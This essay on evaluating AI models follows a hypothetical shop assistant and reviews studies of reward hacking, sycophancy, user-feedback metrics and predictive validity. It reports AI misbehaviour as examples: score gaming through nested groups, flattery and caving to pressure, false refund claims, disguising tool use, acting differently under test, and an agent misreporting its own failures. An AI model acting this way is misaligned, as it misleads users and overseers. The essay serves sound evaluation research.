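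Measures can conflict. *AutoResearch at Production Scale* (2026) describes an agent that improved a system for sorting items into groups. The agent found that it could raise a coherence score by creating ever smaller nested groups, until the deepest held a single item each. Engineers limited the number of levels and added a measure of how usable the groups were. In 15 runs with more than 150 attempts, the agent never met all three targets at once. More tuning wouldn't have helped, because somebody had to decide which target to relax.

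Hidden cases prevent a system from memorising particular answers, but they don't help with a weakness they share with the visible cases. GenDB-V would have done just as well on hidden data from the same generator. A judge that gives higher scores to confident replies will also do so on hidden cases.

Changing the details of a case can expose shortcuts like these as well as memorised answers. Deleting a few rows before the test would probably have revealed GenDB-V's shortcut. The shop can vary the order of charges and the dates in its mock database as well as the amounts. But the team has to guess which pattern a system might be using. It also has to check that each change doesn't alter the right answer, since moving a delivery date back by two days can make a valid refund invalid.

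Reading transcripts or code can also reveal exploits that nobody thought to test for. Neumann found the numbering rules this way, after a simple calculation showed that the results were suspicious. The shop's team should start with its highest-scoring conversations. Reading takes time and expertise, though, and a persuasive reply can fool a person as well as a model judge.

The team can also limit how hard it optimises, for example by stopping early or rejecting prompts that change the assistant's replies too much. But the score doesn't show when to stop, because it can keep rising after quality has begun to fall, as it did in both the ten-day example and the reward-model experiments. The team therefore needs a second measure that it doesn't optimise, such as an expert's monthly review of 50 random conversations. That review is slower and noisier than the suite, so it may detect a decline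 only after it has affected customers.

Holmstrom and Milgrom suggest another kind of limit: putting the tasks that are easy to measure in one job and the rest in another. The shop could have one component decide on refunds and optimise it hard against the payment records. A separate prompt would write the replies, and the team would change it only after people had read the results. This protects the clarity of the replies from the pressure to improve refunds, but it adds a handover between the two parts, and the team would still need to test that the reply states the refund correctly.

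## Measuring what users prefer, do and achieve

Until now, the online shop's team has decided what counts as a good reply, either directly or through graders it chose. Customers can also provide evidence. They can say whether they liked a reply (approval), their later actions may suggest whether it helped (behaviour), and the shop can check whether they got what they came for (achievement).

Measures of what users prefer, do and achieve can give conflicting results for a single conversation. Suppose the assistant says "Your refund is on its way" when no refund exists. The customer gives the reply a thumbs-up and doesn't write again for a week, so approval and behaviour both look good, but the customer never receives the money.

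| | How the shop could collect it | Who is missing | What it rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval | Thumbs-up and thumbs-down, or votes between two replies | The many customers who never rate | Replies that please at the time |
| Behaviour | Logs of return visits, repeat contacts, and staff edits to the assistant's drafts | People who gave up or phoned instead | Anything that moves the count, including confusion |
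| Achievement | Payment records, follow-up calls, randomised trials | People who don't answer or won't take part | Solving the problem the team chose to measure |

Teams often compare two versions of a product with an A/B test, which assigns users to the versions at random. If the test is large enough, a difference in the results probably comes from the versions and not from the users. But the test doesn't show whether the team is comparing the right thing.

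### Who gives ratings, and what they reward

Suppose 80% of the shop's customers are satisfied with their conversations, and 2% of satisfied customers and 10% of dissatisfied ones leave a rating. Only 44% of the ratings will be positive. If the shop then adds a friendly closing line and 4% of satisfied customers leave a rating, the positive share rises to 62%, although the assistant solves no more problems. An A/B test wouldn't correct for this, because the new version changes who leaves a rating.

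Meta's paper *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports that users of its Meta AI chatbot mark about 0.1% of messages with a heart. Hearts cluster in conversations about companionship, recommendations and personal writing, and users often send them to end a chat warmly. Meta chose hearts partly because they correlated with retention. When the share of hearts on a user's first day was 10 percentage points higher, the odds that the user was still active in the second week were 8% higher. However, people who already like a product may be more likely both to send hearts and to come back.

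The researchers trained a reward model to predict hearts and added it to the rewards for helpfulness and safety. They then tested two new versions on live users, with at least a million prompts for each. A small weight on hearts raised the rate of hearts by 9.7% and lowered the offline helpfulness score by 4%. A larger weight raised the rate by 28% and lowered helpfulness by 16%. The 28% gain amounts to about 280 extra hearts per million messages, so little can be inferred from it about how most users felt.

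The heart-trained models were more cheerful and asked about half as many follow-up questions. The share of replies containing "bye" rose from 0.72% to 2.8% in the more heavily optimised version, which sometimes said goodbye in several turns in a row. The reward model was also poor at telling true answers from false ones. For the shop, losing half the follow-up questions would be worse than too many goodbyes, because the assistant needs those questions to sort out disputed charges.

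### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI had a similar problem with ChatGPT, on a much larger scale. When it updates a model, it trains the model on examples of good replies and then applies reinforcement learning with several reward signals, such as whether answers are correct, safe and liked by users. For an April 2025 update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, it added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

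According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), this and other changes, including ones to memory and data freshness, had each looked beneficial separately. Together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, the tendency to flatter people or agree with them more than the facts justify.

The update generally did well in OpenAI's offline evaluations, including those that tested behaviour. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a New York Times investigation (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), reports that a handful of candidates reached A/B tests and that one, known internally as HH, stood out. Four employees told the reporters that users preferred HH's replies and were more likely to return to it daily.

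Some expert testers who tried the model by hand, however, said its behaviour felt "slightly off". OpenAI says nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy in this testing, because some testers were more concerned about tone and style. But sources told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone found HH too eager to validate users and set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. Either way, OpenAI's release checks included no test for sycophancy, although Anthropic had developed one in 2022. OpenAI weighed the testers' impressions against good scores and satisfied users, and decided to launch.

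The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. Users soon complained of absurd flattery. When one mockingly proposed a "soggy cereal cafe", ChatGPT replied that the idea had potential. OpenAI also acknowledged more serious effects, such as fuelling anger and urging impulsive actions. Late on Sunday it changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage, and on Monday it began a full rollback, which took about 24 hours. The restored version, from March, was also somewhat sycophantic. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, described "the last couple of" updates as too sycophantic, and Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that these included the March version.

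OpenAI said in its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give more weight to long-term satisfaction. In a longer account in May, it said it would now treat problems with behaviour, such as deception or an unsuitable personality, as reasons to block a launch, even if the evidence was qualitative and the A/B tests looked good. It was adding sycophancy tests to the release process and planned to let volunteers try some updates early. It also promised to announce even subtle updates and list their known limitations.

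User feedback still has value. OpenAI notes that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, and users made the problem obvious within two days. But user approval was an incomplete definition of quality. OpenAI used it in training and again in the A/B tests, which looked at ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage, so the tests were unlikely to reveal problems with behavior that the training had rewarded.

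*Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) tracks sycophancy through the stages of training and finds that much of it appears before training on preferences begins. A test for sycophancy would therefore have been needed even without the thumbs-up reward.

### How researchers now test for sycophancy

A test for sycophancy has to compare a reply with something other than the user's reaction, such as the correct answer to a factual question. The tester asks a question and, if the model answers correctly, disagrees. *Don't Blame The Preferences* counts how often a model changes a correct answer to an incorrect one under such pressure. It counts changes in the other direction separately, since correcting a mistake is not a failure.

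Huang (2026), in *Measuring LLM Sycophancy under Sustained Multi-Turn Pressure*, had a language model play a persistent but mistaken user for up to 25 turns. Every model tested gave in more often as the conversation went on, so short tests underestimate sycophancy. When a model's reasoning was visible, it often still contained the correct position even as the reply conceded the point, so more knowledge wouldn't fix these failures.

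Personal advice often has no right answer, so researchers compare models' responses with people's. *ELEPHANT* (2025) found that models offered emotional validation in 76% of cases and people in 22%. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) tested 11 models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. The forum's members had voted that the writer was in the wrong in every post, but on average the models said the writer wasn't at fault in 51% of them. Reddit voters can be wrong about ethics, but a model that sides with the writer half the time is probably responding to who is asking.

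Cheng and colleagues also had 800 participants discuss a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot, which the researchers had made either sycophantic or not. Those who got the sycophantic version rated themselves about 25% more in the right and were about 10% less willing to repair the relationship. Yet they rated its replies about 9% higher in quality, trusted it more and were more willing to use it again. The study measured intentions rather than later behaviour. But because the researchers assigned the chatbots at random, it is better evidence than the GPT-4o episode that people can rate the worse adviser more highly and be more willing to return to it.

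Tests also need realistic context. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (Calacci, 2025) used two weeks of conversations from 38 people and found that a stored profile of the user raised one measure of sycophancy by 45% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. A suite that starts every case with a blank conversation would not detect this increase.

OpenAI now measures sycophancy both on fixed messages and in live traffic. The *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that the rate on fixed messages fell from 0.145 for the latest GPT-4o to 0.052 for GPT-5's main model. In early A/B tests, sycophancy fell by 69% among free users and 75% among paying users.

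Some users still preferred the old model. When OpenAI announced that it would retire GPT-4o in February 2026, Fortune (2026) reported protests from people who found its successor cold, although only 0.1% of ChatGPT's users still chose GPT-4o each day. These users may have lost something valuable. A model can be warm without agreeing with everything, so a suite that scores warmth and agreement separately can help developers keep the warmth while reducing the agreement.

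### When behaviour points the wrong way

Measures of what users do can improve when a product gets worse. Kohavi, Deng and colleagues (2012) report in *Trustworthy Online Controlled Experiments* that a bug in an experiment caused Microsoft's search engine, Bing, to show users very poor results. Two of the company's main measures rose, queries per user by more than 10% and revenue per user by more than 30%. People had to search again to find what they wanted, and the advertisements looked more relevant next to bad results.

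Kohavi and colleagues explain the mistake by splitting the total number of queries into three parts:

queries per month = users × sessions per user × queries per session

An A/B test fixes the number of users in each group, so it can't show whether a change attracts more users. Queries per session can rise because users are struggling or fall because they have given up. Sessions per user is the metric to increase, since satisfied users come back more often.

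Suppose a typical user makes 10 visits a month with 2 queries each, 20 in total. Worse search results raise this to 2.2 queries per visit and the total to 22, and a short experiment would record only this increase. If disappointed users later cut their visits to 8 a month, the total falls to 17.6, 12% below where it began.

Bing's preferred measure, how often users return, would not have helped OpenAI catch the flattery in GPT-4o, because users also returned more often to the flattering version. People usually visit a search engine to find something and can easily try another if it fails, but they may return to a chatbot either because it is useful or because it flatters them.

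A customer's return can be a good or bad sign for the shop. A customer who writes again within three days about the same order probably still has a problem, while one who returns in three months to buy another pair of shoes is probably satisfied. Repeat contacts can also fall because customers have given up on the assistant and started phoning, so the shop should count phone calls and charges that customers dispute through their banks as well.

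Edits have the same weakness. An unedited draft may have been good, or a busy employee may have sent it without reading it.

### People making medical decisions with a chatbot

Measuring achievement means checking whether people did better at what they were trying to do. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, *Nature Medicine*, February 2026) did this for medical decisions in a randomised study.

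Three doctors wrote ten scenarios, such as a student who gets a sudden, severe headache at the cinema, and agreed on the best course of action for each. The five options ran from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions that could plausibly explain the symptoms. The researchers then asked 1,298 adults in the UK to imagine being the patient, choose what to do and name the conditions they had considered. Participants used either one of three language models or, in the control group, whatever they would normally use at home, which was mostly internet search or their own knowledge. Each group gave 600 responses.

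The researchers also gave the scenarios directly to the models. This lets a reader follow the right answer from the model to the person:

| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone names a relevant condition | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Conversation with a participant mentions one | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| Participant's final answer includes one | under 34.5% | under 34.5% | under 34.5% |

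People in the control group had 1.76 times the odds of naming a relevant condition compared with people who used a model. The models alone chose the right course of action 56.3% of the time on average. Participants chose correctly about 43% of the time, with no significant difference between those who used a model and those who didn't.

Some of the loss happened because people left out necessary information. In 16 of 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the first message was incomplete, and in 7 of those the person added more symptoms later. More was lost when people chose among the models' suggestions. The models mentioned 2.21 conditions per conversation on average, and only 34% were correct. Of the conditions people finally listed, 38.7% were correct, barely better than if they had picked from the suggestions at random.

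The models also made mistakes of their own. Two people sent very similar descriptions of a bleed around the brain. One was correctly told to seek emergency care, but the other was told to lie down in a dark room.

Tests without human participants would have missed most of the difficulty people had in using the models. In some scenarios, people using the models scored below 20%, even though the models alone scored above 80% on related medical exam questions. When the researchers replaced the participants with patients simulated by a language model, the simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, and their results did not predict which scenarios real people would find hard.

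The study used imaginary illnesses, so it can't show how people behave when they are frightened or in pain. It ran between August and October 2024, and models have improved a lot since then. Bean and colleagues expect newer models to score higher on medical benchmarks but don't know whether people using them will do better. A model that asks about missing symptoms and commits to a clear recommendation might close much of the gap between how models perform alone and how people perform with them. The percentages are therefore a poor guide to current chatbots, but it is worth repeating the comparison between models alone, people with models and people without them for each new generation of models.

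### Whether programmers finish sooner

Time saved is another kind of achievement, and people can be bad at judging it. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial by METR. Sixteen developers completed 246 tasks on open-source projects they had worked on for an average of five years. The trial randomly assigned each task to either allow or forbid AI tools.

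Before starting, the developers expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had cut it by 20%. Tasks actually took 19% longer with AI than without it, so a survey of the developers would have given the wrong result.

That result describes the effect of early 2025 tools on programming, not the current effect of AI. METR began a larger study in August 2025 with 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones. In February, METR (2026) reported that tasks took the returning developers 18% less time with AI, with a plausible range from 38% less to 9% more. The estimate for the new developers was 4% less time, with a range from 15% less to 9% more.

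METR considers even these figures unreliable and probably too low. More developers now refused to take part because they didn't want to work without AI, and a cut in pay from $150 to $50 an hour probably also reduced participation. Between 30% and 50% of the participants said they held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One participant completed none of the tasks that had to be done without AI. Others worked on something else while an agent ran, which made it hard to measure how long a task took.

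Suppose AI saves 10% of the time on half of a developer's tasks and 80% on the other half. If all the tasks would take equally long without AI, the true saving is 45%. But if the developer withholds every task on which AI saves 80%, the trial measures only 10%. The bias in METR's study was surely smaller, since only a minority of developers and tasks were missing, but it also makes the measured saving too low. METR thinks AI probably speeds up developers more than it did in early 2025, but calls its data very weak evidence of how much more.

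*Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on AI-assisted programming, says the estimate for the original developers was essentially unchanged in the follow-up. This is hard to reconcile with a change from 19% slower to 18% faster, although some of that change may be due to chance because only ten developers returned.

The review also describes a problem that a trial of individual tasks can't detect. By May 2026, data from 22,000 developers on 4,000 teams showed that individuals' gains had persisted, but the time spent reviewing code, the number of bugs per developer and the number of incidents per code change had grown several times faster than those gains. The time some developers saved may have created extra work for their colleagues. The shop could miss a similar problem if it measured how quickly the assistant closes conversations but not the time staff spend fixing its errors.

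### What users can judge and what experts should

The best argument for user measures is that users know what they wanted. Han and colleagues point out that professional annotators follow researchers' guidelines, which may not match ordinary people's priorities. Product teams are also poor at guessing those priorities. Kohavi and colleagues report that only a third of the ideas tested at Microsoft improved the measure they were meant to improve. The shop's two support managers, who disagreed about jokes in replies, can run an A/B test to see which version customers prefer.

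This argument is much weaker when users can't tell whether an answer is right. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, studied more than 500,000 conversations that users of Anthropic's Claude had rated. A classifier flagged those in which the assistant might distort a person's beliefs, values or actions, and these got more positive ratings than average. Ratings were well below average where people had acted on the advice in ways that didn't reflect their own values, and these people often showed signs of regret. But ratings were above average where people had come to believe something false, presumably because they hadn't realized it was false.

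These are observational data from people who chose to leave ratings, and nobody knows how the same people would have rated a better reply. Still, the pattern suggests a limit to OpenAI's plan to give long-term satisfaction more weight. Waiting longer to measure satisfaction helps only if the user eventually discovers the error.

In such cases, someone who knows more has to set the standard. For conversations with people in distress, OpenAI worked with more than 170 mental-health experts and reported that its updated model gave 65% to 80% fewer responses that fell short of the desired behaviour. That measures how well the model follows the experts' advice. Showing that people were better off would take a separate study. Experts can also be wrong. Physicians disagreed about more than a fifth of the HealthBench cases, and METR's experienced developers misjudged their own speed.

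A team can divide the work by asking whether a user could check a given quality before rating it. The shop's customers can judge whether a reply was clear and polite and whether they had to repeat themselves, but they can't see whether a refund exists in the payment system.

The two kinds of standard also need different roles, because in a weighted average enough charm could make up for a false statement. Han and colleagues suggest pursuing hearts only where the helpfulness score is already high. Similarly, the shop can first reject any version that makes more false statements about refunds or breaks the policy more often, then use customers' ratings and repeat contacts to choose among the rest. It contacts a random sample of customers two weeks after their conversations, including those who never left a rating, to ask whether the problem was solved. For those who don't reply, it checks payment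 records.

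## Checking whether the suite predicts real use

The online shop follows up with customers and calculates its resolution rate, the share whose problems were solved. The team can compare this rate with what they expected from the evaluation suite's scores. Predictive validity is the degree to which scores predict results in real use. A suite can have it in some respects but not others. For example, it might correctly identify the better of two versions but greatly overstate how well both work.

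### Keeping a record of forecasts

The check takes five steps:

1. Choose one result from real use, and decide how and when to measure it.
2. Before each release, write down the change in that result that the suite's score implies.
3. Give the new version to a random half of customers, measure the change, and repeat this over many releases.
4. Read conversations from the releases where the forecast was wrong.
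5. Revise the suite, and test the revision on later releases.

The team has to write down its forecast before seeing the result because a miss is easy to explain away afterwards. If the resolution rate falls, somebody will remember doubting that the higher score meant much. The first forecasts can simply be "up" or "down". After several releases, the team may learn that a four-point gain in the score usually raises the resolution rate by about one point, and can start to forecast the size of the change.

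The team should compare changes in the suite score with changes in the resolution rate, because similar levels can be a coincidence. A score of 80% could match a resolution rate of 79% even if the suite is too hard on refunds and too easy on disputed charges, because the errors offset each other.

Over twelve releases, the shop's record looks like this:

| | Resolution rate rose | Resolution rate didn't rise | Total |
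|---|---|---|---|
| **Score rose** | 5 | 4 | 9 |
| **Score didn't rise** | 1 | 2 | 3 |

The suite forecast an improvement nine times and was right five times, or 56%. But the resolution rate rose in six of the twelve releases, so anyone could have been right 50% of the time by always forecasting an improvement, without running any tests. With these totals, a score unrelated to the resolution rate would do at least this well half the time.

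Twelve releases are too few for this kind of count. Even if all six improvements had come when the score rose, the probability of that happening by chance would be 9%. The team can learn more by plotting how much the score changed with each release against how much the resolution rate changed.

The live results are noisy too. If the shop follows up 2,000 customers for each version and about 70% of their problems were solved, the standard error of the difference is 1.4 points. When a new version is truly one point better, the measured change will therefore have the wrong sign about a quarter of the time. A perfect suite would seem to miss a quarter of those releases. For correlations, the effect of noise is

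measured correlation = true correlation × √(*s* × *u*)

where *s* is the share of the variation in score changes that is real, and *u* is the same share for changes in the resolution rate. If half the variation in each is noise, a true correlation of 0.8 will look like 0.4. The team should work this out before it throws away a suite for predicting badly.

Reading the misses helps separate these explanations. Suppose the resolution rate in one of the four disappointing releases fell by less than the margin of error. In two others, the replies had become more confident and the model judge had passed more false statements. In the fourth, a sale had brought many requests for exchanges, which the suite didn't cover. The first miss gives the team no reason to change anything. The next two call for a new check of the judge, and the last calls for new test cases.

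The team can test the revised suite only on later releases, because it chose these repairs to fix the suite's misses on the twelve old versions.

### The versions that never shipped

The shop has live results only for versions it released, and it released most of them because they scored well. Suppose the team writes 40 new versions. The score rises for 20 of them, of which 14 would help customers, and falls for the other 20, of which only 6 would help. The suite is useful, but if the team releases only the first 20, it will see 14 improvements in 20 releases. A worthless suite would give the same result if 70% of all the team's ideas were good. The team can't tell whether its suite is useful or worthless without trying some versions that scored badly.

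Selection also weakens correlations. If the correlation between score changes and live changes is 0.6 across all candidates, and the team releases only the better-scoring half, the correlation among the released versions will be about 0.41, assuming both kinds of change follow a normal distribution. Employers face the same problem when they check a hiring test using only the people they hired.

The three releases in the shop's record whose scores didn't rise are also an unrepresentative sample. The team must have had some other reason to release them. Perhaps a support manager had read the replies and liked them. These releases were therefore probably better than most versions whose scores didn't rise, which makes the suite look less useful than it is.

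The best remedy is to give a few rejected versions to a small random share of customers, as long as those versions pass every check on refunds and privacy. If that is too risky, a rejected version can draft replies to live messages without sending them, and staff can judge the drafts.

The team can also test the suite by making the product worse on purpose. Jain, in *How we compare model quality in Cursor*, describes a live experiment at Cursor, which makes an AI coding tool. The company removed the agent's semantic search, which finds code by its meaning, to see where it mattered most, and found that it mattered for questions about large codebases, among other things. If a suite predicts real use, its score should fall on the same kinds of request when the search is removed.

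### Code that passes the tests but not the review

In March 2026, METR published a study of how well SWE-bench Verified's automatic tests predict whether a project's maintainers would accept a code change. Four active maintainers from scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest reviewed 296 changes that five AI models had written for 95 of the benchmark's 500 tasks. Most of these changes had passed the tests. The maintainers worked on GitHub, much as they normally would, and METR didn't tell them whether a person or a model had written each change.

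METR also mixed in 47 human-written changes that the projects had already accepted. The maintainers accepted only 68% of these, which shows how much such decisions vary. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 68%, so a model with 34% of its changes accepted would score 50%.

After this adjustment, the models still scored an average of 24.2 points higher on the tests than with the maintainers. Without it, the gap was 34.9 points. Together, these gaps imply that the models passed the tests on a little under 60% of tasks, and that the maintainers would have accepted a little under a quarter of the models' changes, or about a third after the adjustment.

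Some rejections were about style or the project's coding standards. In other cases, the change passed every test but broke other code or didn't fix the reported problem. The results were similar when METR used a more generous standard, which counted a change as a success if the maintainer thought it was more than 80% of the way to being acceptable.

The order of the models changed too. METR estimated how long a task, measured in human working time, each model could complete with a 50% success rate. GPT-5 came second of the five models when scored by the tests, at 39 minutes, but tied with the oldest model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, at 2 minutes when scored by the maintainers' decisions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 came first both ways, but its estimate fell from 50 minutes to 8. These estimates are unstable because the benchmark's tasks don't vary much in length. Still, METR found that GPT-5's code quality,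 which the tests don't measure, was substantially weaker than that of the Anthropic models.

The size of the gap is less certain than METR's margins of error suggest. They leave out the uncertainty in the 68%, which comes from only 47 changes and has a standard error of about 7 points. If the true figure were 61%, the gap would be about 20 points, and if it were 75%, about 27. METR also assumed that maintainers would reject every change that failed the tests, although the SWE-bench audits found many tests that reject valid fixes. In METR's own small check, this happened on one of 27 tasks.

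The study is also a poor guide to current models, because the newest one it tested, Claude Sonnet 4.5, is more than a year old. Each model had one attempt and no feedback, while human programmers usually revise their work after a review. METR thinks better prompting could fix many of the problems and doesn't claim that the models were incapable of acceptable work.

The study also does not establish that the gap is growing. Acceptance by maintainers improved 9.6 points a year more slowly than test scores, but the evidence for this difference was weak. When METR counted only models that led the field when they were released, the difference was 4.1 points a year, with a standard error of 12.1.

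The shop can use human work as a baseline, as METR does. A support manager could review a mix of replies from the assistant and staff without knowing who wrote each one. If the manager would have sent only 80% of the staff's replies, a figure of 70% for the assistant is much less poor than it would otherwise seem.

### Replaying old conversations with a new model

METR kept the benchmark's tasks and changed the grader. Another approach is to replace the tasks with a sample of real use. *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes how OpenAI does this with ChatGPT. OpenAI takes recent conversations with the current model, cuts each one off after a user message, and has the new model write the next reply. Graders then count how often the new replies contain particular kinds of unwanted behaviour, and that rate is the forecast. After the release, the same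 graders assess real conversations with the new model, so anyone with access to the data can check the forecast.

The full study in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues) used about 1.3 million conversations from the releases of GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. It tracked 20 behaviours, such as producing disallowed sexual content or inventing the result of a web search.

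For GPT-5.4, the researchers registered their forecasts publicly on 6 March 2026, before the release. They then made the simulation more realistic and registered new forecasts on 20 April. The model was in use by then, but nobody on the team looked at the outcomes until the next day, so the new forecasts couldn't have been fitted to the results. The researchers made the forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 in retrospect.

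The researchers compared the simulation with OpenAI's "challenging prompts", a set of real messages that had led earlier models to misbehave. OpenAI uses results from these prompts when it decides on a launch. The comparison covers nine kinds of disallowed content over three releases, which makes 27 changes:

| Direction of change forecast correctly | Simulation | Challenging prompts |
|---|---|---|
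| Behaviours whose rate changed by a factor of 1.5 or more | 12 of 13 (92%) | 7 of 13 (54%) |
| All behaviours | 20 of 27 (74%) | 16 of 27 (59%) |

The second row is closer to what a team would experience when deciding whether to launch, because nobody knows before a release which changes in rates will be large. The first row is more impressive, though, and large changes matter most. Three of the six misses by the challenging prompts in the first row were ties. No model had produced an unsafe reply to the prompts about extremism, so those prompts couldn't show whether the problem would grow.

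The forecasts were less accurate at predicting actual rates. OpenAI reports a typical error of a factor of 1.5, so if the real rate were 10 cases per 100,000 replies, a typical forecast would be 15 or about 7. The worst error for GPT-5.4 was on "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its browser tool to do arithmetic but presents this as a search. The simulation forecast 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high.

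Forecast and real rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale across 60 comparisons, but much of that could come from common behaviours staying common and rare ones staying rare. A harder test is whether the simulation predicts real rates better than assuming that nothing will change. For GPT-5.4, the simulation's forecast was closer to the real rate than the previous model's rate was on 11 of 20 behaviours, but its average error, by the measure the researchers had registered, was no lower. It did better on behaviours whose rates changed by a factor of 1.5 or more, where it was closer on 8 of 11. The shop should apply the same test to its own suite, because it is easy to predict that refunds will go worse than order-status questions.

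Williams and colleagues also traced the source of the errors by replaying GPT-5.4's own conversations with GPT-5.4 itself. Any difference from its real behaviour then had to come from the simulation, not from a change in what users asked. The largest errors came mainly from the simulation, probably because OpenAI had generated the replies with different software from the live product's. With a perfect simulation, the largest remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5. A team that replays conversations should start with this check, because it can be run on the current model without waiting for a release.

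Replaying a conversation is harder when the assistant can act. If the shop replays a customer's request for a refund, the order database has to look as it did that day, and the new version must not send anyone real money. OpenAI tried to solve this for coding agents by having a language model imitate the tools. Another model then tried to tell the real session from the imitation. It picked the wrong one only 11.6% of the time when the imitator had no extra information. When the imitator had the original session, a copy of the code from that time, examples of past tool results and read-only access to outside services, the figure rose to 49.5%, about what guessing would give.

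Real conversations also don't look like a test, which helps because a model may behave better than usual when it recognises one. When Williams and colleagues used GPT-5.2 to classify transcripts, it labelled 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of simulated ones as evaluations. The figure was at least 98.9% for conventional test sets.

Outside researchers can't use OpenAI's private conversations, so Williams and colleagues repeated the exercise with WildChat, a public collection of chats with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 from 2023 and 2024. The average error was a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent private data. Predictions from WildChat also identified which of two models would misbehave less 63.9% of the time, against 50% for guessing. That is surprisingly good for such old conversations, but the accuracy depends on the behaviour. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*,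 Sheahan and Carroll (2026) found that errors were about 37 times as large for six behaviours tied to tools and longer tasks, such as misreporting what a tool had done. Most WildChat conversations are short and include little of that kind of work.

The method has limits even with ideal data. It can't be expected to measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages, so a developer still has to search deliberately for rare and dangerous failures. It also covers only one reply at a time. All these forecasts concern unwanted behaviour, and a model could avoid all 20 kinds and still be of little use. For the shop, a replay could estimate how often a new version will falsely say that a refund has gone through, but not whether customers would get their money, because that depends on what they do after reading the reply.

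### When stored data and live users disagree

Developers of recommender systems, which choose the articles, films or products that a website shows each visitor, have dealt with this problem for much longer. A common offline test hides an item that somebody clicked on and checks whether the system would have recommended it. But people can click only on what they were shown, so the test favours systems that resemble the one in use when the clicks were recorded.

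*Offline and Online Evaluation of News Recommender Systems at swissinfo.ch* (Garcin, Faltings and colleagues, 2014) compares several recommenders on a Swiss news site, first on stored data and then with live readers. Recommending the most popular stories was the best strategy offline and the worst live. A likely reason is that readers would have found the popular stories anyway. Predicting those clicks raised the recommender's offline score, but showing live readers stories they had already seen added little.

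The shop would make the same mistake if it scored the assistant by how closely its replies matched what staff had written. An assistant that solved a disputed charge better than staff had would lose points. Replayed conversations have a milder form of the problem, because the customer's last message responded to the old assistant. If the new version had asked for the order number earlier, the customer might never have written that message.

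Cursor built its own suite, CursorBench, after noticing that public benchmark scores no longer matched how developers received new models, according to Anthropic's customer story *Working at the frontier*. The cases imitate how people ask for help. One consists of an error report and the word "fix". Another blames the wrong part of the program to test whether the model will challenge the user.

Many of the tasks come from requests by Cursor's own engineers. A tool traces finished code back to the request that produced it, which gives the team a realistic task and a solution that somebody accepted. Requests that engineers gave up on leave no finished code, so this method probably misses some of the hardest ones. This is similar to the shop's problem with unreleased versions.

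Cursor then compares its scores with live measures. Jain reports that CursorBench's ranking of models matches those measures more closely than public benchmarks' rankings do. This is the right comparison, but Jain doesn't say in the text how close the match is, and Cursor has a stake in the ranking because it sells its own models alongside other companies'. Cursor also looks for several live measures to move together instead of relying on one, which makes the check harder to game. However, a team with many measures can usually find one that agrees with its suite, so it should still name its main measure in advance.

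The live experiments catch changes that look correct to a grader but feel worse to developers. The team also checks good scores. When Claude Fable 5 set a record of 72.9% on CursorBench, the team suspected cheating and read the model's reasoning on the hardest tasks. The team concluded that the model was solving problems no earlier model had solved.

### Testing models on an organisation's own work

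Epoch AI has tested models on jobs its own staff do regularly, such as designing graphics and planning research, and judged the work by the standards it applies to employees. In the first round, described in *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra did best, each meeting 65% of the rubric items on average.

Epoch would have rejected or sent back the work on every task if a person had submitted it, so the 65% figure doesn't mean Epoch could hand over that share of the work. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra allowed the models it was testing too little text to finish, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then reported those failures as a key finding about the models. That would have misled anyone who relied on the report, however many other rubric items the report met.

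*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, November 2026) reported on six models, including the two in its title, which lead Epoch's own capabilities index. None of the six met the standard for an employee. The index may still rank models correctly, but leading it doesn't mean a model can do a job unsupervised.

Epoch's results probably make progress look slower than it is. The researchers removed a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable chart at the first attempt, and Epoch now partly automates that step. If Epoch removes each task once models can do it, the remaining tasks will always be ones models fail. Epoch is also one small research organisation, and other employers may have different standards.

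The Remote Labor Index applies a similar standard to freelance projects. People compare a model's work with what a paid professional delivered and decide whether a client would accept the model's version. According to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects when the benchmark came out, and Claude Fable 5 has since reached 15.8%. Better agent software may account for part of the rise.

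GPT-5.5 succeeded on 6.3% of these projects, but on GDPval it had matched or beaten professionals 84.9% of the time. Both figures come from people comparing AI output with paid human work. However, the freelance projects include architecture, animation and 3D design, while many GDPval tasks ask for documents and spreadsheets. A company that hires animators would have forecast very poorly from the GDPval score, and a law firm could be just as wrong relying on the freelance score.

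## Keeping a suite current and deciding releases with it

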